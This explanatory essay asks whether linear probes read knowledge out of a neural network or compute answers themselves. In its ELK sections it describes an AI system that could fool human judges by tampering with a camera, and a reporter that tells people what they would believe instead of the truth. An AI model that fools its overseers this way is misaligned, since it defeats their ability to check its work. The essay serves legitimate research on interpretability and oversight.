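# Do linear probes only read what a neural network knows, or can they infer it themselves?

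## What is a linear probe, and what is the restriction to linear probes meant to prevent?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers attach to a trained neural network to find out what information the network holds partway through its computation. The network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input, such as a photograph or a sentence, are called its activations. They can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a large language model, this vector has thousands of entries, with no labels to show what each one represents.

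The probe turns this vector, h, into an answer to one question. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

For a yes-or-no question, the probe's answer is yes if the score is above zero. The probe can also apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had weights 1, 3 and 4 and a constant of 0.5. The score would be 2 − 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, and its sigmoid would be about 0.82. Geometrically, the probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, and its answer depends only on which side of the boundary the activations fall and how far from it they are.

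To train a probe, researchers run the network on labeled inputs, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the probe's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted such classifiers to every layer of several image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many locations. Their probes chose among many classes, so each class had its own row of weights, and a softmax (the many-class relative of the sigmoid) turned the scores into probabilities. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe given too many activations may overfit, which makes its accuracy uninformative. The usual standard is therefore that a fact is linearly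 decodable if some linear probe recovers it accurately on inputs outside the probe's training set.

This is a much narrower property than the presence of information. Alain and Bengio illustrate the gap with a picture of a lion next to a hex dump, the raw bytes of an image file printed as text. The hex dump contains more information than the picture, but only the picture would help a person in time to run away. The same goes for layers. A layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so it cannot add information about the input; it can only preserve it, lose it or rearrange it. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, the error on held-out photographs fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth. The network had put what was already there into a form that a weighted sum could use. (The comparison isn't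 perfectly clean. They averaged each channel over the image before probing, and the last block has 2,048 channels against 256 in the first, so the later probes also had more numbers to work with.)

### The diamond in the vault

A classifier with trainable parts might compute the right answer itself instead of only reading it from the network. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which this would matter a great deal.

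A building full of sensors and actuators protects a diamond, and an AI system operates the actuators. The core of the system is a predictor, a trained network that takes the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches over many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to human judges. But some sequences produce a good-looking video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera, and the judges can't distinguish these from sequences that keep the diamond safe. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must still represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, since it could hardly have predicted the video correctly otherwise.

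So the information exists, and the problem is to extract it. Simply asking a language model is unreliable because, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, training on human text favours the likely continuation, and people often write false things. Christiano and colleagues instead add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions. A linear probe is a very simple reporter. Humans answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" for situations that they fully understand, and training fits the reporter to those answers. The hope is that it will also answer correctly in situations that humans don't fully understand.

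Two quite different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with probabilistic links between them. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". A *direct translator* finds the diamond's position in the predictor's variables and converts it into the human's terms. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, runs the inference a person would make from them, and answers with the person's conclusion.

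The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the labelled situations, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their answers differ when a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two such worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second, while the human simulator answers "yes" in both. If some of the labels were wrong, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

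The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one member of a larger class of reporters that work out answers themselves and ignore the predictor's conclusions. Some of them may reason in a way no human would. They have all learned to answer questions of human difficulty, and they have no source for the answers to harder ones. The post rejects the idea that the problem is deceit by a reporter that aims to please, and this seems right for the purposes of probing. The worry is that a probe could be any member of this class, not only a human simulator.

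A milder version of the ambiguity arises with real models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They then used seven methods to fit linear probes to the activations from Alice's prompts. They note that the labels in that setting could equally describe the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output.

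### Penalties on complexity and computation time

Christiano and colleagues first tried to separate the two reporters with better training data, for instance by letting the person who planned a piece of tampering supply the label. Against each improvement they could describe a reporter that did somewhat better inference of its own and still fitted every label. They therefore turned from the data to the reporter, and considered training it to minimise

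loss on the answers + λ × penalty

where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Since both reporters answer the training questions equally well, the first term is the same for both and the penalty decides which one training prefers.

One candidate is a penalty on complexity, which their sample code measures by the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. The hope is that this favors a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain an entire human model of the world, with all its concepts and the relations among them, while the translator only needs to specify where to find each concept in the predictor. One could also train a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator would need just a few concepts while the simulator would still need nearly all of the human model.

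In the counterexample, the human simulator's complexity depends on the human's model, which stays fixed, while the translator's complexity depends on the distance between the human's model and the predictor's, which can grow. For example, a rule for counting the people in a room has to bridge more levels of description as the predictor's model moves from molecules to atoms to fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't particularly realistic, and they work out a more precise one in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only the total count of live cells in large regions, and think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that drifts diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of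 cells. A simulator stores only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the translator, which is the honest reporter, can be the longer program.

The other candidate is computation time. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to run inference over the human's whole model, while a translator can look the answer up. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising the time a reporter takes, or limiting how much it can compute.

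The translator has an advantage here that it lacked when the two were compared on complexity, because it can re-use the results of inference the predictor has already done. The human simulator has to start from scratch each time to make the best inference it can from the video. As before, a large predictor may make the translator's task harder, since looking up an answer in a net with ten trillion variables may mean visiting a great many of them. But the work saved by re-using the predictor's inference may also grow as the predictor grows.

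The counterexample to the time penalty has to assume that inference in the human's model takes little computation, at least for the questions that come up in training. This can't be true of all inference, since a person would need an astronomical amount of computation to infer the plain text of an encrypted message, and the world is full of similar problems. But the human simulator may never have to solve them, because a problem hard enough to stop the simulator may also stop the predictor, in which case it gives the translator no advantage. If the training questions require only easy inference, the simulator needs a constant amount of computation, and a large enough predictor makes translation slower. Christiano and colleagues consider this the least conclusive of their counterexamples up to that point, and they leave open whether some clever set of questions could give the translator a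 lasting speed advantage. The Alignment Research Center later held a contest that drew 197 proposals, and several failed for the same reason, that simulating a human might be both simpler and faster than translating.

These counterexamples show that neither penalty is guaranteed to work, but not how often a real network would resemble them. The Center was looking for a method that works however the predictor reasons, so one coherent case of failure was enough to reject a proposal. That is a much stricter standard than most people would apply to an instrument.

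### Linear probes as a limit on computation

For a layer with d activations, a linear probe has d weights and one constant, and it computes its answer with d multiplications and d additions. It has no loops and no way to make one step depend on the result of another. Both quantities that Christiano and colleagues wanted to penalise are thus small and fixed in advance, however hard the question. Restricting reporters to linear maps can therefore be interpreted as the strictest limit, among methods in common use, on what a reporter may compute. The Center's report proposes penalties and limits in general, but doesn't extend the idea to linear probes.

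The report does come close in an appendix on interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Christiano and colleagues write that extracting the answer to the question about the diamond is relatively straightforward if a single neuron encodes it. (Reading one neuron is equivalent to using a linear probe with only one nonzero weight.) They say the hard cases are those in which a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, because a reporter can then easily "make up" the structure that people are looking for.

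Reporters such as Anthropic's *activation oracles* are at the opposite extreme from a single neuron. They are language models trained to answer arbitrary questions, in ordinary language, about another model's activations. They have a great deal of knowledge of their own, so a correct answer might come mostly from that knowledge rather than from the model under study. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so it can add far less knowledge of its own. The common intuition, which appears in the forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, is that a linear probe can only read out simple directions, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can combine features itself.

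A restriction works differently from a penalty, though. Under a penalty, training picks whichever reporter is cheaper, and some reporter always wins. A restriction can shut out the human simulator and the direct translator together. It is therefore worth splitting the hope behind linear probes into two claims, with names borrowed from logic, where a proof system is sound if it proves only truths and complete if it proves all of them:

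- **Soundness:** whatever a linear probe answers correctly, the predictor had already worked out.
- **Completeness:** whatever the predictor has worked out, some linear probe can read.

Either could hold without the other. A rule that forbade all probes would be sound but useless. A rule that allowed any kind of reporter would keep everything that can be read, but it would also allow every human simulator.

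The Center's two counterexamples cast doubt on soundness and completeness respectively. If inference in the human's model can take little computation, some of it may be simple enough for a weighted sum to perform, which puts soundness in doubt. If translation can be complex, some honest translators are not linear, which puts completeness in doubt. The second problem can arise even without an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that detects the diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If each variable is 0 or 1, no linear probe can perform even this simple test. When both are 0 the answer is yes, so the probe's constant must be positive. Raising either variable alone must change the answer to no, so each weight must be negative and larger in size than the constant. Raising both then pushes the score further below zero, when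 the answer should be yes again.

Some of the contest entries would have let the reporter see only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. The Alignment Research Center replied by describing a predictor that keeps a running list of claims in some internal language, so that where it stores a fact depends on which other facts came first. A linear probe can use every activation, but it applies the same weights to every input, so it would probably also have trouble with a fact whose location changes.

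Both claims depend on the phrase "worked out", which has no formal definition. The informal criteria of Christiano and colleagues are still useful. Among other things, they look for a feature of the network's computation that correlates robustly with the fact in question, where that correlation is why the network succeeds at its own task. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence about the correlation but not about its causal role, which takes a different kind of experiment to test. Even a sound probe might not give the truth about the diamond, because the predictor may have worked out what a human would believe as well as what is true, and a linear probe could read off the human's belief instead.

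The owner of the vault would notice a failure of completeness more easily than a failure of soundness. If completeness fails, the probe may do badly even on the labelled questions, although the owner can't tell from a poor score whether the predictor never worked the fact out or stored it in a form that no weighted sum can use. The owner can't detect a failure of soundness from those questions, because a reporter gets them right whether it infers the answer or reads it.

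## Why expect a linear map to report and not compute?

Scores on labelled questions can't show whether a linear probe reads an answer from the network or computes it. The argument that it reads the answer is based on how little a weighted sum can compute and how networks arrange the results of their own computation.

### The work argument

Suppose a network receives a number n, hundreds of digits long, that is the product of two large primes. A linear probe on one of the network's layers correctly predicts whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and it does so for many numbers outside its training set. Guessing would be right about half the time. Nobody knows how to find that remainder without most of the computation needed to factor n, which is enormous for numbers of this size. The probe computes only one weighted sum, so the network must have done nearly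 all the computation.

The same reasoning applies to any question that has a minimum price in computation. The network and the probe together form a procedure for answering it, so together they must do at least as much work as the cheapest possible procedure:

network's work ≥ cheapest procedure's work − probe's work

A linear probe does a small, fixed amount of computation, while a large network performs billions of operations on any input, so it is easy to show that the network does more. The argument depends on what those operations achieved. No flat boundary could sort the inputs into the right answers, but the layers turned them into activations that a flat boundary can sort. If the question is hard, the layers did the hard part in that transformation.

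Even if the network does nearly all the work, the probe may still do the last step, such as the tenth step of a ten-step problem. For example, the predictor in the vault might represent that the door opened and that something now covers the camera, and a probe might add these two signals to reach a conclusion that the predictor did not compute. The network may also have computed a different quantity that merely correlates with the answer on the inputs at hand.

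For easy questions, the argument doesn't rule out that the probe works out the answer itself. Whether a film review is favourable depends largely on which words it contains, and a weighted sum of word counts classifies many reviews correctly without any network. Answering such a question needs no more computation than the probe does, so the inequality doesn't require the network to have done any.

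It isn't obvious which side of this line the human simulator falls on. Computing a person's belief about the diamond from raw video takes far more than one weighted sum. But a probe starts from the predictor's activations, which may already represent what the camera shows, and the step from there to what a person would conclude could be short.

The forum post *Whack a mole with a broken hammer* describes a small experiment to which something like the work argument applies. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, transcripts of a simple login protocol. The protocol is a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules as events occur. The transcripts list the events but never the state, so a reader has to deduce the state from the events. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the correct state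 88.6% of the time.

Many of those answers might require only a list of which events occurred, so the informative cases are the ones where only the order of events determines the state. In those cases the probe reached 80.8%, while no method that ignores order could exceed 60.4%. This is good evidence that the model had combined the events in sequence, though it doesn't rule out every shortcut, since a rule based only on the last event also depends on order. However, the probe couldn't distinguish two failed logins from a locked account at any layer, even when the prompt stated that three failures lock an account. The model had apparently not counted the failures, and the probe couldn't learn to count them itself, even with labels for both states.

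### Pressure from the last layer

The work argument explains why a successful probe is evidence of work inside the network, but not why the results should be in a form that a weighted sum can read. Alain and Bengio give a reason to expect that form, based on the final layer of a classifier.

The last layer of an image classifier has the same form as a linear probe. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Since the last layer can only draw flat boundaries, the loss can approach zero only if the earlier layers have made the classes separable by such boundaries. Training therefore pushes the activations entering the last layer towards linear separability. A probe trained on those activations to predict the same classes nearly duplicates the last layer, and it is hard to see what it could infer that the network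 doesn't.

The argument is convincing when a probe uses the last activations before the output to predict the classes that the network learned to output. Alain and Bengio describe any linear separability in earlier layers as a by-product. They were surprised that it rose steadily with depth in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and left the reasons for later research.

A language model also ends in a linear map, which gives a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training favours whatever helps this map predict the next token. It doesn't favour representing a fact about a diamond unless that fact bears on the next token, and even then the fact doesn't need a direction of its own in the last layer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review more recent proofs that the softmax and the cross-entropy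 loss encourage linear structure, but these guarantees, too, hold only for the last layer. They also cite experiments in which linear probes for the sentiment of a text do best in the middle layers and worse towards the end, which pressure from the output can't explain by itself.

A smaller experiment by Alain and Bengio bears on whether probes contribute anything of their own. They built a network for recognising handwritten digits, with 128 layers of 128 units each, that was too deep to train until they added a connection carrying the input past the first half of the layers. Their probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half, although its weights weren't zero. The probes were trained with the correct labels but could not make up for the missing signal.

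In the other experiment, which is less reassuring, they probed a small digit-recognition network before training, when its weights were still random. The probes' error on test images fell from 8% to 2% through the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Everything before that point is a linear function of the pixels, so a weighted sum of the pixels can recognise about 92% of these digits without a network. The random layers then made the task easier still, although they had learned nothing. Digit recognition is evidently easy in the sense of the work argument, and a good probe score on it is not evidence that training taught the network to recognise digits.

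### What the next layer can use

To explain why middle layers should also hold facts in linear form, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, look at the network from the inside. A feature, for them, is roughly a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a word. They call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, so that the activations are a sum:

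h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here x₁ is the strength of the first feature on the current input and W₁ is its direction. Suppose W₁ is (1, 0, 1), W₂ is (0, 1, 0), and the two features have strengths 2 and 5. The activations are then (2, 5, 2). A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. With weights ½, 0 and ½, the weighted sum is 2, which is the strength of the first feature, regardless of the strength of the second. The neuron has therefore selected the first feature in a single step. Positive weights make the feature excite the neuron, and negative weights make the feature inhibit it. If the network had stored the feature in a nonlinear form, it would have needed at least one more step to decode it.

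A neuron first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, as a linear probe does. A linear probe therefore gives an outside observer the same access to a layer that a single neuron in the next layer has. This favours completeness, because a network that is about to use a fact benefits from storing it in a form the next layer can read. It also gives some support to soundness, because a neuron in the next layer could have read anything the probe reads.

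Elhage and colleagues give further reasons to expect linear storage. A neuron that matches its input against a template responds more strongly to a better match, so the most obvious algorithms produce a graded value along a direction. Separate directions may also help a network to generalise, since a linear map that handles a feature correctly on one input will apply to very different inputs that share it. Linear functions also account for the vast majority of a network's arithmetic. Nonlinear storage is still possible if the network uses several layers for it, and they construct an example. They describe their view that it is generally inefficient as an intuition.

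They also stress that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. Users of linear probes hope for this arrangement, in which the network does the difficult nonlinear computation and the probe undoes a simple encoding.

I put less weight on the argument for soundness than on the one for completeness. The fact that a neuron could select a feature doesn't show that any neuron does. Neurons are also the smallest parts of a network that compute, so a probe as powerful as one neuron can do a little computation of its own. The argument for completeness has a gap too, because overlapping directions can interfere with one another, so a probe may not read a feature cleanly even when the network stores it along a direction.

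### A test with random labels

None of these arguments measures how much a probe contributes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure one kind of contribution by training probes on labels they had assigned at random, which the network could not have worked out.

Their network was ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and the real task was to label each word with its part of speech. The standard set has 45 labels, such as singular noun, plural noun and adjective. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 labels at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary. They drew common labels more often than rare ones, so that the mix resembled the real task's. Each word kept its label in every sentence, so if "dog" was assigned the adverb label, every occurrence of "dog" was labeled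 an adverb.

No rule of grammar can predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word from its activations and remember its label. Apart from lucky guesses, it can succeed only on words that occurred in its training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high selectivity does well on grammar even though it is bad at memorising.

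They trained on the roughly 40,000 sentences of the standard training set and measured accuracy on other sentences, with these results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

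On the real task, the linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units are practically tied. On the random labels, the linear probe makes four times as many errors, 28.8% against 7.2%. The nonlinear probe could therefore have got most of its answers on the real task from a lookup table it learned in training. This is the best quantitative support so far in this argument for using only linear probes, but other constraints help too. A probe with only 10 hidden units memorises less than one with 1,000, and so does a linear probe that must first reduce the activations to 10 weighted sums. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training and was the usual method for keeping probes simple, hardly helped the nonlinear ones.

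Still, the linear probe gave the right label for 71.2% of the words in sentences it had never seen. The labels did not exist when ELMo was trained, and ELMo could not have computed them. The probe took the identity of each word from ELMo and learned the connection between word and label itself, so soundness, taken literally, fails here. How many arbitrary connections such a simple probe can store depends on how many labellings flat boundaries can produce, which in turn depends on the number of dimensions.

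Hewitt and Liang also trained ten probes of each kind on the real task and found that the two kinds made different mistakes. The nonlinear probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probes made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probes separately detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun, then combined them into a conclusion that wasn't in the activations. If so, this is a small, harmless example of a reporter that infers. The difference between the two kinds can only be one of degree, though, because a linear probe can also add up two signs and give the highest score to the label that both support.

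In a harder task, probes had to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree, such as the verb a subject belongs to. Because this involves pairs of words, the simplest probe was bilinear, meaning that it multiplied the activations of one word by those of another and took a weighted sum of the products. It was 89.0% accurate, compared with 92.3% for a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer. In the control task, each word type was randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The bilinear probe scored 82.4% on this task and the nonlinear probe 93.0%, slightly higher than its score on the real task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about the tree isn't available to a bilinear function. The results are also compatible with the nonlinear probe having done some of the parsing itself, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish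 the two explanations.

They therefore reject the comparison of probes to thermometers and compare them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. This comparison seems right, but control tasks test only one skill, memorisation. A lookup table doesn't help with words that weren't in the probe's training data, whereas a human simulator applies general rules and would keep giving answers in new situations. A probe could be very bad at memorising and still make inferences of this kind, and its selectivity would be high.

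### Whose accuracy is it?

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found another problem with selectivity when their own results contradicted each other. Instead of using a separate probe, they put a trainable prefix in front of the text, a series of artificial tokens whose vectors they adjusted, and had the language model GPT-2 give the part of speech itself. To check how much the prefix learned on its own, they repeated the test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Accuracy on the real labels dropped from 94.28% to 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common label. By this measure, the prefix learns almost nothing on its own.

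The control task gave the opposite verdict. With random labels and the trained GPT-2, prompting reached 74.48%, a linear probe 48.75% and a probe with a hidden layer 69.58%. Prompting thus had the lowest selectivity of the three. To find out why, Li and colleagues ran the control task on the random copy as well. If control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, the state of the network shouldn't matter. It mattered a great deal:

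| Method | Trained GPT-2, random labels | Random GPT-2, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.75% | 35.76% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 69.58% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 74.48% | 7.66% |

So control accuracy depends on both the probe and the activations. When the activations clearly mark which word is present, it is easier to train any probe to attach a label to that word. Hewitt and Liang's results show the same pattern. They used the same kind of linear probe each time and changed only the activations. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the probe's score on random labels, which was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. When they replaced ELMo's layers with an untrained network on top of its basic word vectors, the score was 75.7%.

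The objection weakens selectivity as a measure of a single probe and makes comparisons between networks hard to interpret. It matters less for my comparison between a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same ELMo layer, since both had the same access to the identity of the words. The two probes of Li and colleagues are harder to compare, because the linear one was given only GPT-2's last layer, while the nonlinear one was given a learned mixture of all the layers. The objection also doesn't make the probe sound, because however clearly the activations identify a word, they don't contain a label that someone drew at random afterwards. Other researchers have proposed measuring the length of the description that a probe needs instead of its accuracy, which would at least take the size of the lookup table into account.

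### How recent work justifies the choice

Many researchers who use linear probes today give a shorter justification than any of these. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) studied models that are given a description of someone turning left or right several times and asked what the person sees at the end. They fitted linear probes at every layer, and explain in a footnote that they chose linear probes because nonlinear ones led to the same conclusions in preliminary experiments.

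That check may be enough for their purposes, since if both kinds of probe agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice between them. But the probes could agree because both read the fact or because both infer it. The probes' results are more helpful on this point than the footnote. The probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, as expected, since the text states both. The text doesn't state the person's absolute orientation, which requires adding up the turns, and here the probes did much worse at every layer. They did better on models with visual training, which were also better at the task itself. In those models, accuracy on orientation rose through the first 20 layers and fell in the last eight. If the probes could add up the turns themselves, they should have done well on orientation too, because they could read each turn almost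 perfectly. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore some evidence that linear probes recover only what the network has worked out, at least on a question that involves turning in circles, which a weighted sum handles badly.

Others appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. A substantial fraction assumed the hypothesis without testing it, to justify linear probes and related tools. Lee and colleagues object that evidence for one feature in one layer of one model may not carry over to another, and they want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim of linearity. The appeal is also somewhat circular, because part of the early evidence for the hypothesis came from successful linear probes. Even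 if the hypothesis were true of every feature, it would only give us reason to expect that a linear probe can find what the network has stored. The same probe could still learn to predict things the network never stored, as it did with the random labels.

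## How much inference can a linear map do on its own?

Besides memorising random labels, a linear probe can draw an inference that the network never made. When a layer represents several separate pieces of evidence, a weighted sum can combine them into the conclusion that Bayes' theorem prescribes. Minsky and Papert (1967) mention this result in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* as one of their reasons for studying linear classifiers, and credit it to earlier work by Minsky and Selfridge.

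### Adding up evidence

Let T be the hypothesis that someone has stolen the diamond, and let x₁, x₂, … be cues, each equal to 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the cues are independent given the hypothesis. This means that among thefts, the presence of one cue makes the others neither more nor less likely, and that the same holds among the cases without a theft. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds of T as the prior odds multiplied by one factor per cue, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

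log-odds of T = ln[P(T) / P(not T)] + Σ ln[P(xᵢ | T) / P(xᵢ | not T)]

Call the probability of cue i in a theft pᵢ, and its probability otherwise qᵢ. The cue contributes ln[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)] to the sum when it is absent and ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) when it is present. The difference between these two amounts is the cue's weight:

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − ln[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)]

Everything else goes into the constant b, so the log-odds are b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, which is a linear probe's score. The sigmoid function converts log-odds into a probability, so a linear probe with these weights gives exactly the probability that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would.

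Suppose the predictor in the vault represents three cues: the door opened at night, the load on the pedestal changed, and a van stopped outside. Each cue is present in 80% of thefts and 10% of other cases. Thefts are 10% of all cases. The predictor uses the cues separately to predict details of the video, and never combines them into an estimate of whether a theft occurred.

A cue that is present multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a cue that is absent multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 = 2/9. Presence and absence thus differ by a factor of 36, and each weight is ln 36 ≈ 3.58. The constant is ln(1/9) + 3 ln(2/9) ≈ −6.71. The probe's answers are:

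| Cues present | Score | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.71 | 0.1% |
| 1 | −3.13 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 61% |
| 3 | 4.04 | 98% |

If the probe answers yes whenever the probability of theft is above one half, it is right in 96.4% of cases. With only one of the cues, the best strategy is to answer no every time, because the probability of theft is only 47% even when that cue is present. That strategy is right in 90% of cases. The whole gain from 90% to 96.4% comes from the probe combining the cues.

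Nobody has to tell the probe the percentages. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probabilities are correct, so training on enough labelled cases will find these weights. The cues don't need a neuron each, either. If the predictor stores them along three directions, none of which is a combination of the others, there are weights on the activations that respond to each cue by 3.58. (Other features stored along overlapping directions would add noise.)

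Twenty cues have more than a million possible combinations. Unlike a lookup table of memorised labels, a probe with 20 weights and a constant can classify all of them, including combinations that never occurred in its training data.

If a predictor knew about a theft whenever it represented all the evidence for one, it would also know every other conclusion that anyone could draw from what it represents, and soundness would rule nothing out. The criteria of Christiano and colleagues are stricter, since they also require the feature to help the network with its own task. In the example, each of the three cues meets this condition, but their weighted sum doesn't, because no later part of the predictor uses it.

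The result can also hold for cues that vary in strength. Suppose a cue's strength follows one bell curve in thefts and another in other cases. If the curves are equally wide, the log-odds are again linear in the strength. If the widths differ, the log-odds also depend on the square of the strength, which a linear probe can't compute.

Independence matters more. Suppose there are two motion detectors, and a signal from either one is enough to establish that an intruder is present. The true log-odds then rise by the same amount whether one detector fires or both do, and no pair of weights can reproduce that. The probe's probabilities will be somewhat wrong, but its yes-or-no answers may still be right, because a weighted sum with a threshold can test whether at least one detector has fired.

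### A human simulator made of one weighted sum

The same construction gives a human simulator if the cues are instead things the camera shows: the pedestal looks empty, the glass around it is broken, and a stranger is in view. If a person watching the video reasons from these three cues with the same percentages as before, their degree of belief in a theft is the sigmoid of the same weighted sum.

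To predict a video, the predictor has to represent what the video shows. If it represents each of the three visible cues along its own direction, a linear probe can give each cue a weight of 3.58 and ignore everything else. Such a probe is a human simulator. When a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, none of the cues appears, and the probe reports a 0.1% chance of theft. The predictor may still represent that the diamond is in the robber's van, along a direction that the probe ignores.

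Like any human simulator, this probe fits people's labels at least as well as a direct translator would, and training may produce a blend of the two. Suppose the predictor stores the real state of the diamond and its appearance on camera as two features of equal strength, along perpendicular directions. In the labelled cases the two always agree, and half the cases are thefts. The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so a penalty on the squares of the weights makes them equal. If someone then steals the diamond while the picture stays the same, the two features cancel and the score is zero. The probe gives a 50% chance of theft, although the predictor represents the diamond as stolen and a person looking at the picture would believe it was safe.

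This shows that a human simulator can be linear, but not that it usually would be. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample to a penalty on computation time works only if inference in the human's model takes little computation, and three multiplications and three additions are about as little as inference can take. But a person's model of a vault probably has more than one stage. Footprints and a missing badge might suggest that an employee is involved, which in turn might suggest a theft. Once it is clear that an employee is involved, further signs of it add nothing to the case for theft, but a weighted sum would still count them. A linear probe can only approximate this kind of two-stage inference, unless the predictor has already computed the intermediate conclusion and the probe can read it.

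### Exclusive-or and parity

A linear map can't make some very simple inferences. Suppose the vault has two locks, and the guards always turn both keys or neither, so that exactly one turned key means a break-in. Let a be 1 if the first key has turned, and b be 1 if the second has. Then the exclusive-or (XOR) of a and b, written a ⊕ b, is 1 when there is a break-in. No linear test can compute XOR, for the same reason that none can check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, since XOR is the equality test with the answers reversed.

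A linear probe can still score fairly well on XOR. A comment on the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* points out that a probe reaches about 75% accuracy just by computing "a or b", which is wrong only when both are 1. If the four combinations are equally common, no linear probe can do better from a and b alone. If they aren't, a probe can get just the rarest combination wrong. When that combination makes up only 2% of the cases, the probe can be 98% accurate even though it can't compute XOR for all four combinations.

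The obstacle disappears as soon as the activations contain one more number, because

a ⊕ b = a + b − 2ab

When only one key has turned, the product ab is 0 and the sum a + b − 2ab is 1. When both have turned, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so a probe that can read a, b and ab can compute XOR with weights 1, 1 and −2. With the same three numbers, it can compute every other yes-or-no function of two bits. The network can supply ab without multiplying anything, because a single neuron that applies the ReLU to a + b − 1 gives 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A probe can succeed on XOR only if a and b interact in at least one feature, but only experiments can show whether language models contain such products of unrelated facts.

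Minsky and Papert turned this into a general measure of difficulty. They defined the order of a property as the smallest k for which a weighted sum of tests, each using at most k inputs, can decide the property. "And", "or", "a but not b" and "at least M of these" all have order 1, so a linear probe that can read the inputs can compute them. "Exactly M of these" and XOR have order 2.

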